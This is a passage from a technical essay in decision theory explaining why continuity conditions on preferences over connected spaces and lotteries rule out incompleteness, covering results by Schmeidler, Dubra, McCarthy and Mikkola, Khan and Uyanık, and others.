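They prove this by constructing an incomplete preference on any space that is not connected. Such a space consists of two nonempty open parts, Y and Z. Every option in Z is better than every option in Y, and no other two options are comparable. For any option, the set of better options is either Z or empty, and the set of worse options is either Y or empty. All of these sets are both open and closed, so both continuity conditions hold. The preference is transitive and nontrivial, but it is not complete.

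In this construction, no option is at least as good as itself, so the preference is not a preorder. For preorders, the converse has an exception. If there are only two options and each is a separate piece, the space is not connected, yet any preorder that strictly prefers one option to the other is complete. The converse does hold for preorders when there are at least three options and each single option forms a closed set. We can then add to the construction that every option is as good as itself. At least one of the two parts contains two or more options, and no two different options in that part are comparable.

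*Connected Incomplete Preferences* gives a different converse, which requires checking only one preference instead of all of them. A preference has a jump if x ≻ y for some options x and y with no option strictly between them. A compact space is connected if it has even one complete preference that meets both continuity conditions, has no jumps, and has connected sets of mutually indifferent options. For sets of numbers, compact means closed and bounded. For example, ranking the numbers in the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 by size gives a complete and continuous preference, but it has a jump between 1 and 2, where the space is broken.

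Two variations show why the result needs its other assumptions. In the first, the options are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, ranked by size, and the number −1, which the agent prefers to all of them. There is no jump below −1, because there is no best option among the other numbers. The space is still in two pieces, but it is not compact. The second variation adds the number 1 and makes the agent indifferent between 1 and −1. The space is now compact and there is still no jump, but the set of options indifferent to 1 is itself in two pieces.

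### Spaces in several pieces

Preferences over a space with several connected pieces can have gaps, as the two intervals show. Khan and Uyanık found that few comparisons are needed to rule these gaps out. A preorder that meets both continuity conditions is complete if it contains at least one strict preference within each connected piece and at least one comparison, even an indifference, between each pair of pieces.

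Suppose the agent that ranks each of the two intervals by size also prefers 3 to 0 but makes no other comparison between the intervals. The options worse than 3 then include 0 but not the numbers just above 0, so they do not form an open set. Continuity requires the agent to prefer 3 to some numbers just above 0 as well. The same problem arises at the edge of any partial set of comparisons, so the agent must keep adding comparisons until it has compared every option in one interval with every option in the other.

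The proof adapts the two steps used for connected spaces. In a space with several pieces, a set that is both open and closed contains all of any piece it intersects. So if x ≻ y, every option in x's piece or y's piece is better than y or worse than x. Suppose v and w form a gap. By the assumed comparisons, some option in v's piece is strictly better or worse than some option in w's piece. As before, one of these two options is then worse than both v and w, or better than both. The set of all such options is open and closed, so it contains all of v's piece or all of w's piece. This is a contradiction, because the set contains neither v nor w.

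Economists meet such spaces when some goods come only in whole units. Suppose an option consists of an amount of money and a whole number of houses. For each number of houses, the possible amounts of money form a connected piece, and there is no continuous path from one house to two. Such models usually assume that more money is better for a fixed number of houses, and that some amount of money would compensate for having fewer houses. The first assumption gives a strict preference within each piece, and the second gives a comparison between any two pieces. Khan and Uyanık conclude that John Broome did not need to assume completeness separately in his 1972 theorem on equilibrium in such an economy.

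Eilenberg's result remains true on a space with two connected components but can fail on a space with three. Khan and Uyanık give an example with three separate intervals, each ranked by size. Every option in the second interval is better than every option in the first, every option in the third is better than every option in the second, and every option in the first is better than every option in the third. This preference is complete and continuous and has no indifference between different options, but it is not transitive.

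### Letting the preference decide what is close

Giarlotta and Watson show that a preference with gaps cannot be made continuous by choosing a different notion of which options are close to each other, as long as the space is connected. The preference and the notion of closeness in Schmeidler's theorem are therefore less independent than they seem. Giarlotta and Watson's larger aim is to extend the theorem to pairs of preference relations.

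The order-section topology is defined from the preference alone. Its open sets are those that the two continuity conditions require to be open, together with all sets built from these by unions and finite intersections. For every option x, the conditions require four sets to be open: the options strictly better than x, the options strictly worse than x, the options not at least as good as x, and the options not at most as good as x. In these terms, Schmeidler's theorem is that a nontrivial preorder is complete if its order-section topology is connected.

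The two versions are equivalent. Any topology that satisfies both continuity conditions contains every open set of the order-section topology. If the order-section topology splits the space into two open parts, those parts are also open in the larger topology and split the space there too. So if the space is connected in the larger topology, it is also connected in the order-section topology.

The weak unanimity rule on the square illustrates the theorem for an agent with gaps. With ordinary distances the square is connected, but the rule violates the open condition. The rule satisfies that condition in the order-section topology, where more sets are open. One of these is the set from the first step of the proof, which contains every option that is better than C or worse than B. This set is also closed in the order-section topology, and it leaves out the inside of the upper left quarter,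 so the square is no longer connected. The points (−0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.001), which are almost the same option by ordinary distance, lie in separate parts of the space.

We can always satisfy both continuity conditions by treating enough sets as open. In the extreme case, every set is open, so every preference is continuous and each option is a separate piece of the space. But if an agent has a gap and at least one strict preference, any topology that makes its preferences continuous also makes its space of options disconnected.

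## The theorem for lotteries, and how much of it needs independence

Lotteries over a finite list of prizes form a connected space, so Schmeidler's theorem covers them. His continuity conditions, however, concern all the lotteries close to a given one, while mixture continuity and the strong Archimedean condition concern only the mixtures of two given lotteries. Dubra proved that the conditions on mixtures are enough if the agent also satisfies independence. Take any nontrivial preorder on lotteries over finitely many prizes that satisfies independence. If it has any two of these properties, it has the third:

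- mixture continuity
- the strong Archimedean condition
- completeness

Two of the three implications start from completeness and have short proofs. Proving that the two continuity conditions imply completeness takes more work. Dubra proves it using Schmeidler's theorem, and McCarthy and Mikkola give a direct argument.

### Improving directions

Both proofs use differences between lotteries. For lotteries p and q, the direction p − q lists how much the probability of each prize changes when p replaces q. The changes add up to zero. If p is cocoa for certain and q is a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, the direction is +1 for cocoa, −0.75 for coffee and −0.25 for tea.

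Under independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on this direction, not on the starting point or the distance. For example, moving from a lottery with a 10% chance of cocoa, a 30% chance of coffee and a 60% chance of tea to one with equal chances of cocoa and tea changes the probabilities by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, which are four tenths of the changes above. So anyone who prefers cocoa to the coffee-and-tea lottery must also prefer the lottery with equal chances of cocoa and tea to the other one.

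To prove this in general, suppose p′ ≽ q′ and p − q = λ(p′ − q′) for some positive λ. Let α = 1/(1+λ). Rearranging the equation gives

αp + (1−α)q′ = αq + (1−α)p′.

By independence, αp + (1−α)p′ ≽ αp + (1−α)q′, and the right side equals αq + (1−α)p′. Both sides contain (1−α)p′, so independence gives p ≽ q.

An agent that satisfies independence therefore sorts directions into four kinds: improving, worsening, neutral and gap. The improving and neutral directions together form the cone of improving directions. It is a cone because any positive multiple of a member is also a member. It is convex because the sum of two members is a member: if p ≽ q and p′ ≽ q′, then

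½p + ½p′ ≽ ½q + ½p′ ≽ ½q + ½q′.

Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, pairs a cone of this kind with a second cone of utility functions. A direction belongs to the first cone exactly when it does not lower expected utility for any function in the second. This is the weak unanimity rule again, with the list of utility functions derived from the cone.

Completeness now means that for every direction d, either d or its reverse −d lies in the cone. For an agent with a single utility function, the cone is the half of the space containing all the directions that don't lower expected utility. Under the two unanimity rules, only the changes in the scores u and v matter, so the cone is again the upper right quarter of the plane. The weak rule includes the edges of that quarter, while the strict rule excludes them except for the point (0, 0). Under both rules, the upper left and lower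 right quarters are gaps.

McCarthy and Mikkola show what the continuity conditions mean for the cone.

- Mixture continuity holds exactly when the cone is closed along straight lines: if it contains all of a line segment except one endpoint, it contains the endpoint too.
- The strong Archimedean condition holds exactly when the improving directions are open along straight lines: from an improving direction, a small enough step towards any other direction leads to an improving direction.

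### From straight lines to Schmeidler's conditions

Schmeidler's theorem needs sets that are closed or open in the full sense, not just along lines. The cone makes this easier to show. We reach the lotteries better than p by moving from p in an improving direction, and the lotteries worse than p by moving in the reverse of one. These sets have the same shape for every p, except where the space of lotteries ends, so Dubra only has to show that the cone is closed and that the improving directions form an open set. The proof that the cone is closed uses its convexity.

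For the second part, let u be the lottery that gives every prize the same chance. We can move a little way from u in any direction, so every improving direction is a multiple of p − u for some lottery p that is better than u and gives every prize some chance. We can shift a little probability in p from the last prize to one of the others, or the other way round. With m prizes there are 2(m − 1) such shifts. By the strong Archimedean condition, each shift has a size small enough that the resulting lottery is still better than u. Dubra takes the smallest of these sizes and uses it for every shift. The resulting lotteries are all better than u, and by independence so are all mixtures of them. These mixtures fill a small region with p in its interior. With three prizes, for instance, the four lotteries are the corners of a parallelogram centred on p.

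So every lottery close enough to p is better than u. Both of Schmeidler's conditions hold, the space is connected, and the preferences are nontrivial, so the preferences are complete by Schmeidler's theorem.

### A direct argument

McCarthy and Mikkola's proof uses neither Schmeidler's theorem nor any notion of which lotteries are close to each other. The version below is slightly rearranged. Since preferences are nontrivial, there is an improving direction c. Let d be any direction outside the cone, so d is either a worsening or a gap. We need to show that d is a worsening.

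As t rises from 0 to 1, the direction (1−t)c + td moves in a straight line from c to d. It starts inside the cone and ends outside it. Let s be the value of t at which it leaves the cone, and let e = (1−s)c + sd.

1. The cone contains e, because it is closed along lines and contains everything on the line before e.
2. But e is not improving. If it were, a small further step towards d would still be improving, and the line would not leave the cone at s.
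3. So e is neutral. Since c is not neutral, s is greater than 0.
4. Rearranging gives sd = e − (1−s)c. This is a neutral change combined with a worsening, so d is a worsening.

No direction outside the cone is a gap, and the preferences are complete.

The same steps make sense as a series of choices. Suppose someone prefers cocoa to water, does not hold a career as a clown to be at least as good as one as an accountant, and says that the two careers form a gap. Compare two lotteries. The first gives the clown career with probability t and otherwise cocoa, and the second gives the accountant career with probability t and otherwise water. When t is 0, the first is better. When t is 1, the first is not at least as good as the second. If both continuity conditions hold, there is a last value of t at which the first lottery is at least as good as the second, and there the person is indifferent.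 Even if this value is one in a hundred million, the advantage of cocoa over water exactly makes up for some disadvantage of being a clown, so the person prefers to be an accountant. The two continuity conditions have forced an exchange rate between drinks and careers, which rules out a gap between the two careers.

McCarthy and Mikkola start instead from two improving directions, c and d, and move from d towards −c. The line again leaves the cone at a neutral direction, so d is a positive multiple of c plus a neutral direction. This holds for every improving direction d, and the standard Archimedean condition is enough to show it. The strong condition then extends the comparison to every other direction w. It makes c + εw improving for a small enough ε > 0, so c + εw is also a positive multiple of c plus a neutral direction. Subtracting c and dividing by ε shows that w is a multiple of c,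 positive, negative or zero, plus a neutral direction.

According to McCarthy and Mikkola, Aumann claimed part of this without proof in 1962. He said that mixture continuity and the strong condition together make comparability transitive, which means that if the agent can compare x with y and y with z, it can compare x with z. They call the observation "seemingly overlooked".

### Where the argument stops for the unanimity rules

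Under the weak unanimity rule, let c = (1, 1), the direction from C to A, and d = (1, −1), the direction from E to B. The direction d is a gap. The line from c to d runs through the directions (1, 1−2t) and leaves the cone at t = ½, where e = (1, 0), the direction from C to B.

The cone contains e, as step 1 requires, but step 2 fails. Raising u while leaving v unchanged is an improvement under the weak rule, but any further step towards d lowers v and creates a gap. At t = 0.501, for example, the direction is (1, −0.002). The line goes from improving directions to gaps without passing through a neutral one, so there is no indifference from which to work out an exchange rate between u and v.

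Under the strict rule, the line leaves the cone at the same place, but step 1 fails instead, because every direction before (1, 0) is improving and (1, 0) itself is a gap.

For comparison, take an agent that ranks everything by the single utility u + 2v. The same line leaves this agent's cone at t = ¾, where the direction is (1, −0.5). This direction is neutral because the gain on u exactly cancels twice the loss on v. The direction d lowers u + 2v by 1, so it is a worsening.

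### Probabilities without holes

Step 1 also requires an exact value of t at which the line leaves the cone. Such a value always exists if t can be any real number from 0 to 1, but it may not exist if probabilities must be ratios of whole numbers, and the theorem then fails.

Suppose an agent considers only lotteries over A to E with such probabilities, and applies the weak unanimity rule to two new utilities, u + √2·v and √2·u + v. The scores of these lotteries on u and v are also fractions. Since √2 is not a fraction, two lotteries can tie on a new utility only if they have the same scores on both u and v. So a lottery that scores at least as high as another on both new utilities either scores strictly higher on both or ties on both, and the weak and strict rules coincide. The agent satisfies independence, mixture continuity and the strong Archimedean condition when every probability in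 them is restricted to fractions. But B scores 1 and about 1.41 on the new utilities, and E scores about 1.41 and 1, so they form a gap. The line from (1, 1) to (1, −1) leaves the cone at a value of t that is not a fraction, approximately 0.854.

McCarthy and Mikkola call their axioms and proof purely algebraic. Galaabaatar and colleagues reply that the result does involve topology, because their version of mixture continuity is equivalent to one about closed sets of probabilities. The example supports the reply, since the argument requires the line of probabilities to be connected, although it requires no notion of closeness between options.

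### Infinitely many prizes

The set of lotteries over m prizes has m − 1 dimensions, since the first m − 1 probabilities determine the last one. Many of the options that decision theorists study need infinitely many dimensions. For example, if a prize can be any sum of money, there are infinitely many prizes. McCarthy and Mikkola also want to cover options whose outcome depends on an unknown state of the world rather than on known chances.

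Dubra's proof depends on the number of prizes being finite. It needs a smallest amount among several positive ones, which may not exist when there are infinitely many, because they can come arbitrarily close to zero. The proof that the cone is closed also depends on finiteness, because it uses the fact that a convex set in finitely many dimensions has an interior within the smallest flat space that contains it.

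With infinitely many prizes, the step from lines to neighbourhoods can fail. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the expected amount of money and there is no largest prize. A one-in-n chance of $n, and otherwise nothing, is worth $1 to this agent, whatever n is. As n grows, the chance of winning shrinks to zero, so the lottery approaches getting nothing for certain, which is worth less than $1. The lotteries at least as good as $1 therefore don't form a closed set, although mixture continuity holds. The agent's preferences are complete, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem, but Schmeidler's conditions fail here and cannot be used to prove it. The direct argument still works because it uses only lotteries in the plane that contains c and d, so the number of other dimensions doesn't matter.

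Dimension does matter for agents with gaps in their preferences. McCarthy and colleagues ask when a set of utility functions can represent such an agent by the weak unanimity rule. If there are finitely many dimensions, or they can at least be listed one after another, independence and mixture continuity guarantee such a representation. If there are too many dimensions to list, as when a prize can be any real number of dollars, some preorders satisfy both axioms but have no such representation, a result that McCarthy and colleagues write surprised them.

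### Weaker axioms than independence

Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, show that Dubra's theorem still holds when either of two weaker axioms replaces independence. Ruling out gaps therefore doesn't require full independence, which many people violate in Allais's problem.

One is betweenness. If x is better than y, every mixture of the two is worse than x and better than y, and if x and y are equally good, every mixture is as good as either. Betweenness concerns only mixtures of the two options being compared, and has no third lottery that dilutes both. It is compatible with the usual choices in Allais's problem. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to $2,500, 0.9 to $2,400 and 0 to nothing, and values a lottery by the average utility of its tickets, but counts each losing ticket five times. The value of a mixture is then always a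 weighted average of the values of its parts, so betweenness holds. The values in Allais's problem are as follows:

| Lottery (100 tickets) | Value |
|---|---|
| $2,400 for certain | 0.9 |
| 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400, one for nothing | 92.4/104 ≈ 0.888 |
| 33 tickets for $2,500, 67 for nothing | 33/368 ≈ 0.090 |
| 34 tickets for $2,400, 66 for nothing | 30.6/364 ≈ 0.084 |

The agent violates independence by choosing the certain $2,400 in the first pair and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Karni and Safra's result implies that an agent that departs from independence in this way can still be forced to have complete preferences if it meets both continuity conditions.

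The other axiom, cone-monotonicity, is related to betweenness. When the prizes are numbers, such as sums of money, it follows from a very weak requirement called monotonicity with respect to first-order stochastic dominance, which is that the agent prefer a lottery to any lottery it dominates. One lottery dominates another if, for every sum, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that sum or more. For example, a coin toss between $100 and $10 dominates a coin toss between $90 and $10. It is hard to think of anyone who wants more money and would reject this requirement on reflection. It makes shifting probability from a smaller sum to a larger one an improvement whatever the starting lottery, but the agent's judgment of other kinds of shift may depend on the starting lottery.

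### Without any such axiom

Galaabaatar and colleagues go further and drop independence without replacing it. They also weaken transitivity. Their Theorem 1 applies to a weak preference on a generalised mixture set induced by the preference's indifference relation. If the preference is nontrivial, reflexive, semi-transitive, mixture-continuous and Archimedean, and indifference is transitive, then the preference is complete and transitive. Reflexive means that every option is at least as good as itself. They state mixture continuity as Herstein and Milnor do, with closed sets of probabilities. The Archimedean condition is the one restricted to gaps, with one half for changes to the better option and another for changes to the worse one.

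A generalised mixture set is a set of options with a mixing operation that obeys the usual rules of probability up to indifference. For example, suppose a lottery gives x or y with equal chances. The agent must be indifferent between a 50% chance of that lottery, with y otherwise, and a 25% chance of x, with y otherwise.

The proof applies Schmeidler's method to the numbers from 0 to 1 instead of to the space of options. These numbers are the probabilities with which any two options can be mixed, and they form a connected space whatever the options are.

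For this to work, the Archimedean condition must first yield open sets. Suppose a mixture of x and y is better than z. By mixture continuity, every nearby mixture is either better than z or forms a gap with it, and the gaps occupy open intervals of probabilities. Take such an interval close by. The mixture at its nearer end is comparable with z, and so is better than z. The Archimedean condition then requires that some combination of this mixture with one from inside the interval also be better than z. But that combination lies inside the interval, so it forms a gap with z, which is a contradiction. There are therefore no gaps nearby, and the mixtures better than z correspond to an open set of probabilities. The same holds for the mixtures worse than z.

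Schmeidler's first step was that whenever x ≻ y, every option z is better than y or worse than x. To obtain it here, look at the mixtures of x and z and ask which are better than y or worse than x. Semi-transitivity implies that the answer is the same if we replace "better" by "at least as good" and "worse" by "at most as good". The set of probabilities is therefore both open and closed. It contains the probability at which the mixture is just x, so it contains every probability, including the one at which the mixture is just z. (Galaabaatar and colleagues prove this step by a longer route. They follow the line from x towards z past the last mixture that is as good as x, and show that there would have to be another one further on.)

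For the second step, suppose u and v form a gap. As in Schmeidler's proof, some option is then better than both or worse than both. If x is better than both, the probabilities at which a mixture of x and u is better than both u and v again form a set that is both open and closed. This set contains the probability at which the mixture is x but not the one at which it is u. That is impossible, because a set of numbers from 0 to 1 that is both open and closed within that range contains either all of them or none. The first step also gives transitivity. When x is better than y and z is worse than y, z cannot be better than y, so it must be worse than x.

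If an agent is never indifferent between two different options, the two transitivity assumptions hold automatically, so nontriviality, reflexivity and the two continuity conditions are enough to imply completeness and transitivity. However, Galaabaatar and colleagues prove that such an agent is possible only if the options correspond to an interval of numbers, as lotteries over two prizes do.

### What independence still does

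Only one of the three implications in Dubra's theorem fails when we drop independence and use these exact definitions, including the strong form of the Archimedean condition.

| Assumed | Conclusion | Without independence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture continuity and the strong Archimedean condition | Completeness | Holds |
| Completeness and mixture continuity | The strong Archimedean condition | Holds |
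| Completeness and the strong Archimedean condition | Mixture continuity | Can fail |

The counterexample in the last row is the agent that prefers every rational probability of a prize to every irrational one. Galaabaatar and colleagues trace the failure to the set of probabilities at which a mixture is at least as good as a given option, which is scattered over infinitely many separate points. Mixture continuity would follow if this set, and the corresponding set for "at most as good", always consisted of finitely many intervals. Independence guarantees this because it makes each set a single interval.

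Independence can also replace the assumption of semi-transitivity. On an ordinary mixture set, where the rules of mixing hold exactly, Theorem 1 remains true without semi-transitivity if every mixture of two indifferent options is as good as either of them. Independence and betweenness each imply this condition.

Dubra's proof uses independence mainly to extend the continuity conditions from straight lines to whole neighbourhoods. Other assumptions can also do this. Uyanik and Khan show that for the traders in Schmeidler's 1969 market model, who choose among baskets of goods, the strong Archimedean condition is equivalent to the open condition.

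### Trying to make room for gaps

McCarthy and Mikkola list several possible responses to their theorem. One is that someone convinced of both kinds of continuity might treat it as a new argument against independence. But by Theorem 1, giving up independence alone doesn't help anyone who wants to keep gaps, because the continuity conditions rule out gaps even without independence.

For example, suppose each option is a chance of winning a single prize. An agent ranks chances of at least 50% by size, and cannot compare a chance below 50% with any other chance. It violates independence because it prefers a certain win to a 60% chance, but cannot compare 50% with 30%, the results of halving both chances. The agent is mixture-continuous, but it violates the second half of the Archimedean condition because it prefers 60% to 50% and cannot compare 60% with any chance just below 50%.

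We can repair this by letting the agent compare only chances strictly above one half. Then 60% is better than 51%, 50.1%, 50.01% and so on, but forms a gap with 50%, and mixture continuity fails. The boundary between the chances the agent can compare and those it can't has to fall on one side or the other. (In the terms of Galaabaatar and colleagues, the first version is fragile and the second flimsy.)

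The wording of the conditions leaves one loophole. The first version of this agent satisfies the strong Archimedean condition if that condition concerns only changes to the better option. Under independence, the corresponding condition on the worse option follows. Without independence, it is a separate assumption, and an agent that rejects it can have gaps.

The simpler wording of mixture continuity also allows incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent sorts the chances of winning into three classes: the rational numbers, the numbers that differ from √2 by a rational number, and all the rest. It is indifferent within each class, prefers the first class to the second, and cannot compare the third with either. Every interval of chances contains members of all three classes, so the agent satisfies both halves of the strong Archimedean condition. It also satisfies the simpler wording, because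 the mixtures of two different chances are never all at least as good as a given third chance. Yet it cannot compare a chance of one half with a chance of π/4, for instance. These gaps come with preferences that an arbitrarily small change in the odds can overturn, which is the kind of abruptness that continuity conditions are meant to exclude.

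## The gaps that remain when one continuity condition is dropped

An agent with gaps in its preferences that strictly prefers at least one option to another must violate mixture continuity or the Archimedean condition. If it keeps mixture continuity, there are gaps arbitrarily close to some of its strict preferences. If it keeps the strong Archimedean condition, there are comparable pairs arbitrarily close to some of its gaps.

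### Keeping mixture continuity: fragile preferences

Gerasimou introduced fragility in *On continuity of incomplete preferences*. An agent's preferences are fragile if it strictly prefers some x to some y, but arbitrarily small changes to x and y can produce a gap. As Khan and Uyanık report, Gerasimou proved that a nontrivial preorder with gaps on a connected space is fragile if it meets the closed condition. Gerasimou considered this a defect. If a tiny change to two options leaves an agent unable to compare them, we may doubt that its original strict preference was sound.

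Galaabaatar and colleagues prove a version for mixtures without using independence. They show that every nontrivial preorder that has gaps and is mixture-continuous, in Herstein and Milnor's formulation, is fragile. Their proof uses a sequence of mixtures, but a shorter one exists.

1. By their Theorem 1, the agent must violate the Archimedean condition. So there are options x ≻ y and a third option z such that (1−ε)x + εz is not better than y for any ε strictly between 0 and 1. (The violation may instead concern changes to y, and then the argument is the same with the preferences reversed.)
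2. By mixture continuity, the values of ε at which this mixture is at most as good as y form a closed set. The set does not contain 0, because at 0 the mixture is x itself. So there is some t > 0 such that no ε below t belongs to the set.
3. For every ε strictly between 0 and t, the mixture is neither better than y nor at most as good as y. It therefore forms a gap with y.

The gaps begin immediately next to x and fill a whole interval of probabilities.

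Their simplest example has two prizes, a and b. The agent prefers a for certain to b for certain, and it cannot compare any other two different lotteries. For example, it cannot compare a lottery that gives a 99.9999% chance of a and otherwise b with getting b for certain. These preferences violate independence. Lotteries over two prizes differ only in the chance of a, so under independence a preference between the sure prizes would settle every other comparison.

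With more prizes, fragile preferences can satisfy independence, as those under the weak unanimity rule do. Under that rule, B = (1, 0) is better than C = (0, 0), but mixing any chance of D = (0, −1) into B creates a gap between the mixture and C. Of the nine preferences among the five options, the six in which the two options tie on one utility are fragile. The other three, such as the preference for A = (1, 1) over C, survive any small enough change.

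Khan and Uyanık point out that when a closed and convex set of utility functions represents the preferences, a fragile preference has a whole open set of those functions, rather than just one, that reverse the ranking of some nearby pair. For example, we can add every weighted average of u and v to the weak unanimity rule without changing any preference. If B then carries a 1% chance of D, every average that gives v more than 99% of the weight ranks C higher, so leaving out v alone would change nothing.

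*Connected Incomplete Preferences* shows that under the weak unanimity rule for lotteries, every maximal set of comparable options is connected. A set is maximal if the agent can compare all its options with each other and adding any other option would introduce a gap. In the five-option example, each maximal set consists of the lotteries whose scores lie on an unbroken path from D to A that never moves left or down. Such a path can pass through B or E, but not both.

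This relies on the utilities being expected values. The same paper applies the weak unanimity rule to the numbers from −1 to 1, with utilities 1 − x² and x − x². The number 1 is better than −1, because they tie on the first utility and 1 scores higher on the second. But no number ranks between them, because every other number in the range scores higher than both on the first utility.

### Keeping the strong Archimedean condition: flimsy preferences

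Khan and Uyanık call preferences flimsy if some gap has comparable pairs arbitrarily close to it. They prove that a nontrivial preorder with gaps on a connected space is flimsy if it meets the open condition. If it were not flimsy, the set of options that form a gap with x would be open for every option x. The set of options worse than x is also open, by the open condition. Together, these two sets contain exactly the options that are not at least as good as x, so the set of options at least as good as x would be closed. The same would hold for the set of options at most as good as x, and Schmeidler's theorem would then rule out gaps.

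Both this result and Gerasimou's require connectedness. The agent that ranks numbers by size within each of two separate intervals, but does not compare numbers across them, has preferences that are neither fragile nor flimsy, because small changes never move an option from one interval to the other.

For mixtures, the corresponding proposition of Galaabaatar and colleagues needs an extra hypothesis. A nontrivial preorder with gaps that satisfies both halves of the strong Archimedean condition is flimsy, provided that the probabilities at which a mixture of x and y is at least as good as z always form finitely many intervals, and likewise for "at most as good as z". (A single point counts as an interval.)

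By Theorem 1, the agent must violate mixture continuity, so for some x, y and z, one of these sets of probabilities is not closed. Suppose it is the set for "at least as good as z". This set consists of finitely many intervals, so one of them must be missing an endpoint. The mixture m at that endpoint is not at least as good as z, so it is either worse than z or forms a gap with z.

If m were worse than z, the Archimedean condition would let us replace m, with some small probability, by a mixture from inside the interval and still get a result worse than z. But that result lies inside the interval, where every mixture is at least as good as z. So m and z form a gap, although mixtures arbitrarily close to m are comparable with z.

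Independence guarantees the extra hypothesis. Without it, a set of infinitely many scattered points need not be missing the endpoint of any interval.

In their example of a flimsy preference, the options are the numbers from 0 to 3. The agent is indifferent among the numbers below 1 and indifferent among the numbers above 2. It prefers every number above 2 to every number below 1, and it makes no other comparisons between different numbers. So it prefers 2.5 to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, but it cannot compare 2.5 with 1. This agent also violates independence, which would extend its indifference between 0 and 0.5 to every pair of numbers.

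The strict unanimity rule gives an example that satisfies independence. B and C form a gap under that rule, but mixing any chance of A into B makes it better than C. The six pairs that are fragile preferences under the weak rule are flimsy gaps under the strict rule, because the options in each pair tie on one utility. By contrast, B and E = (0, 1) form a gap under both rules, and it remains after any small enough change to either option.

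### Which options the agent may choose

An option is maximal in a menu if nothing in the menu is strictly better. Suppose an agent with gaps may choose any maximal option.

Under the weak rule, an agent choosing between B and C must take B, but it may take either if B carries a one-in-a-million chance of D. Under the strict rule, the agent may take C over the original B, even though B scores higher on u and no lower on v, but it must take B if B carries a one-in-a-million chance of A.

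A very small change in the odds can matter under either rule, but the open condition has an advantage when one menu is the limit of others. Suppose the agent may choose C over each of a series of options that approach y. Under the open condition, it may then choose C over y as well, because if y were better than C, the options close enough to y would also be better than C. The closed condition doesn't guarantee this. Under the weak rule, the agent may choose C over B combined with any chance of D, however small, but not over B itself.

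The open condition also makes it easier to find the maximal options. Evren studies agents that follow the strict unanimity rule with a compact and convex set of utility functions, and assumes that the menu contains every mixture of its members. In such a menu, a lottery is maximal exactly when it maximises the expected value of some utility function in the set. We can therefore find everything the agent might choose by maximising one function at a time.

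Under the weak rule, this method can go wrong in two ways. First, it can select too many options. A and B tie for the highest value of u, so an agent who maximises u might choose B even though A is available and better. We could prevent this by using only the averages of u and v that give some weight to both. Each of these averages respects every strict preference, and together they still represent the weak rule.

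But then the method can miss maximal options, because the set of functions is no longer compact. Suppose the menu contains every lottery whose scores lie within 0.3 of the point (0.5, 0.5). A lottery with scores (0.8, 0.5) is maximal, since no other point in this disc scores as high on u. Yet it does not maximise any average that gives weight to v, because a small move up the edge of the disc raises v much more than it lowers u. Evren shows that one of these two problems is typical of preferences that meet the closed condition.

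The method is stricter than maximality when the menu leaves out some mixtures. Let r be a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C, which scores (0.4, 0.4). If the menu is B, E and r, r is maximal because it forms a gap with both B and E. But r does not maximise any average of u and v, because it scores 0.4 on every average, while either B or E scores at least 0.5. Evren treats ruling out r as a refinement of the usual account of rational choice. This is reasonable because a coin toss between B and E scores (0.5, 0.5), so an agent that can toss its own coin has something better than r.

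### Which models keep which condition

Because lotteries form a connected space, every theory of incomplete preferences over them must give up some continuity. Shapley and Baucells's *Multiperson Utility* (1998) keeps the closed condition, in the form of mixture continuity, and represents preferences by a convex set of expected utility functions under the weak unanimity rule. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) use the same rule with continuous utility functions, and their prizes may form any compact metric space, such as all sums of money up to some maximum. In both models, nontrivial incomplete preferences are fragile.

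Models on the open side differ more from each other.

- **Bewley (1986)** locates the gaps in the agent's beliefs. The agent has one utility function and several probability distributions over the possible states of the world, and it prefers an option only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution.
- **Manzini and Mariotti (2008)** assign each lottery an interval of utilities instead of a set of separate ones, and the agent prefers a lottery when its interval lies above the other's.
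- **Evren** uses a compact set of expected utility functions, all of which respect every strict preference and every indifference.

Manzini and Mariotti's model departs from independence. According to Evren, if an agent prefers p to q, the preference will typically disappear when we mix both with a large chance of the same third lottery. This makes sense if utilities are intervals, because the intervals of the two mixtures are both close to that of the third lottery and can easily overlap each other. Manzini and Mariotti's axioms also exclude the case of B, E and r, in which a coin toss between two lotteries is better than a third lottery that forms a gap with each of them.

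Khan and Uyanık list Evren's model among those that drop the open condition, but Evren's representation theorem explicitly assumes that the sets of strictly better and strictly worse lotteries are open. Evren also notes that the model's preferences can meet the closed condition only if they are complete or trivial.

Galaabaatar and colleagues urge caution in calling models that use the open condition flimsy. Many of these models take strict preference as basic, whereas the proposition concerns weak preference, so it has to be adapted before it applies to them. According to Evren, theorists mostly turned to the closed condition after Bewley, even though Bewley's model had proved particularly useful in applications such as the study of security markets.

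### Aumann's weaker condition

An agent can also give up both conditions and keep something weaker. In 1962 Aumann used a condition that McCarthy and colleagues state as follows:

if αx + (1−α)y ≻ z for every α above 0 and up to 1, then z is not strictly better than y.

Under this condition, a mixture that stays better than z as the chance of x shrinks toward zero cannot become worse than z when that chance reaches zero. It may become incomparable to z, which mixture continuity would not allow.

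Mixture continuity makes y at least as good as z, so it implies Aumann's condition. Under independence, the standard Archimedean condition implies it too. If z were better than y, then x ≻ z ≻ y, and z would be better than some mixture of y with a small chance of x, which contradicts the assumption that every such mixture is better than z.

Some preferences satisfy Aumann's condition and independence but neither of the stronger conditions. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another exactly when it scores strictly higher on v and at least as high on u, and is indifferent only when both scores are equal. This combines the two unanimity rules, treating ties on u as the weak rule does and ties on v as the strict rule does. Among the five options:

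- A is better than B and B is better than D, but if A carries any chance of D, it scores lower than B on u and so is no longer better. When that chance is 50% or less, the two form a gap. The standard Archimedean condition fails and the preferences are fragile.
- B and C form a gap, but if B carries any chance of A, it is better than C. Mixture continuity fails and the preferences are flimsy.

Aumann's condition still holds. If mixtures approach y while scoring higher than z on v and at least as high as z on u, then y scores at least as high as z on both utilities, so z is not better than y.

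Aumann wanted a single utility function that assigns a higher expected value to p whenever p ≻ q, and equal values whenever p ~ q. With finitely many prizes, independence and Aumann's condition guarantee that one exists. As Evren notes, maximising it always leads to a maximal option, but we cannot tell from the function where the gaps are. For example, u + v respects all the preferences of the agent just described, yet it gives B the same value as E and a higher value than C, although both pairs are gaps. The same function also respects every preference under the weak and strict unanimity rules, so we cannot use it to tell the three kinds of agent apart.

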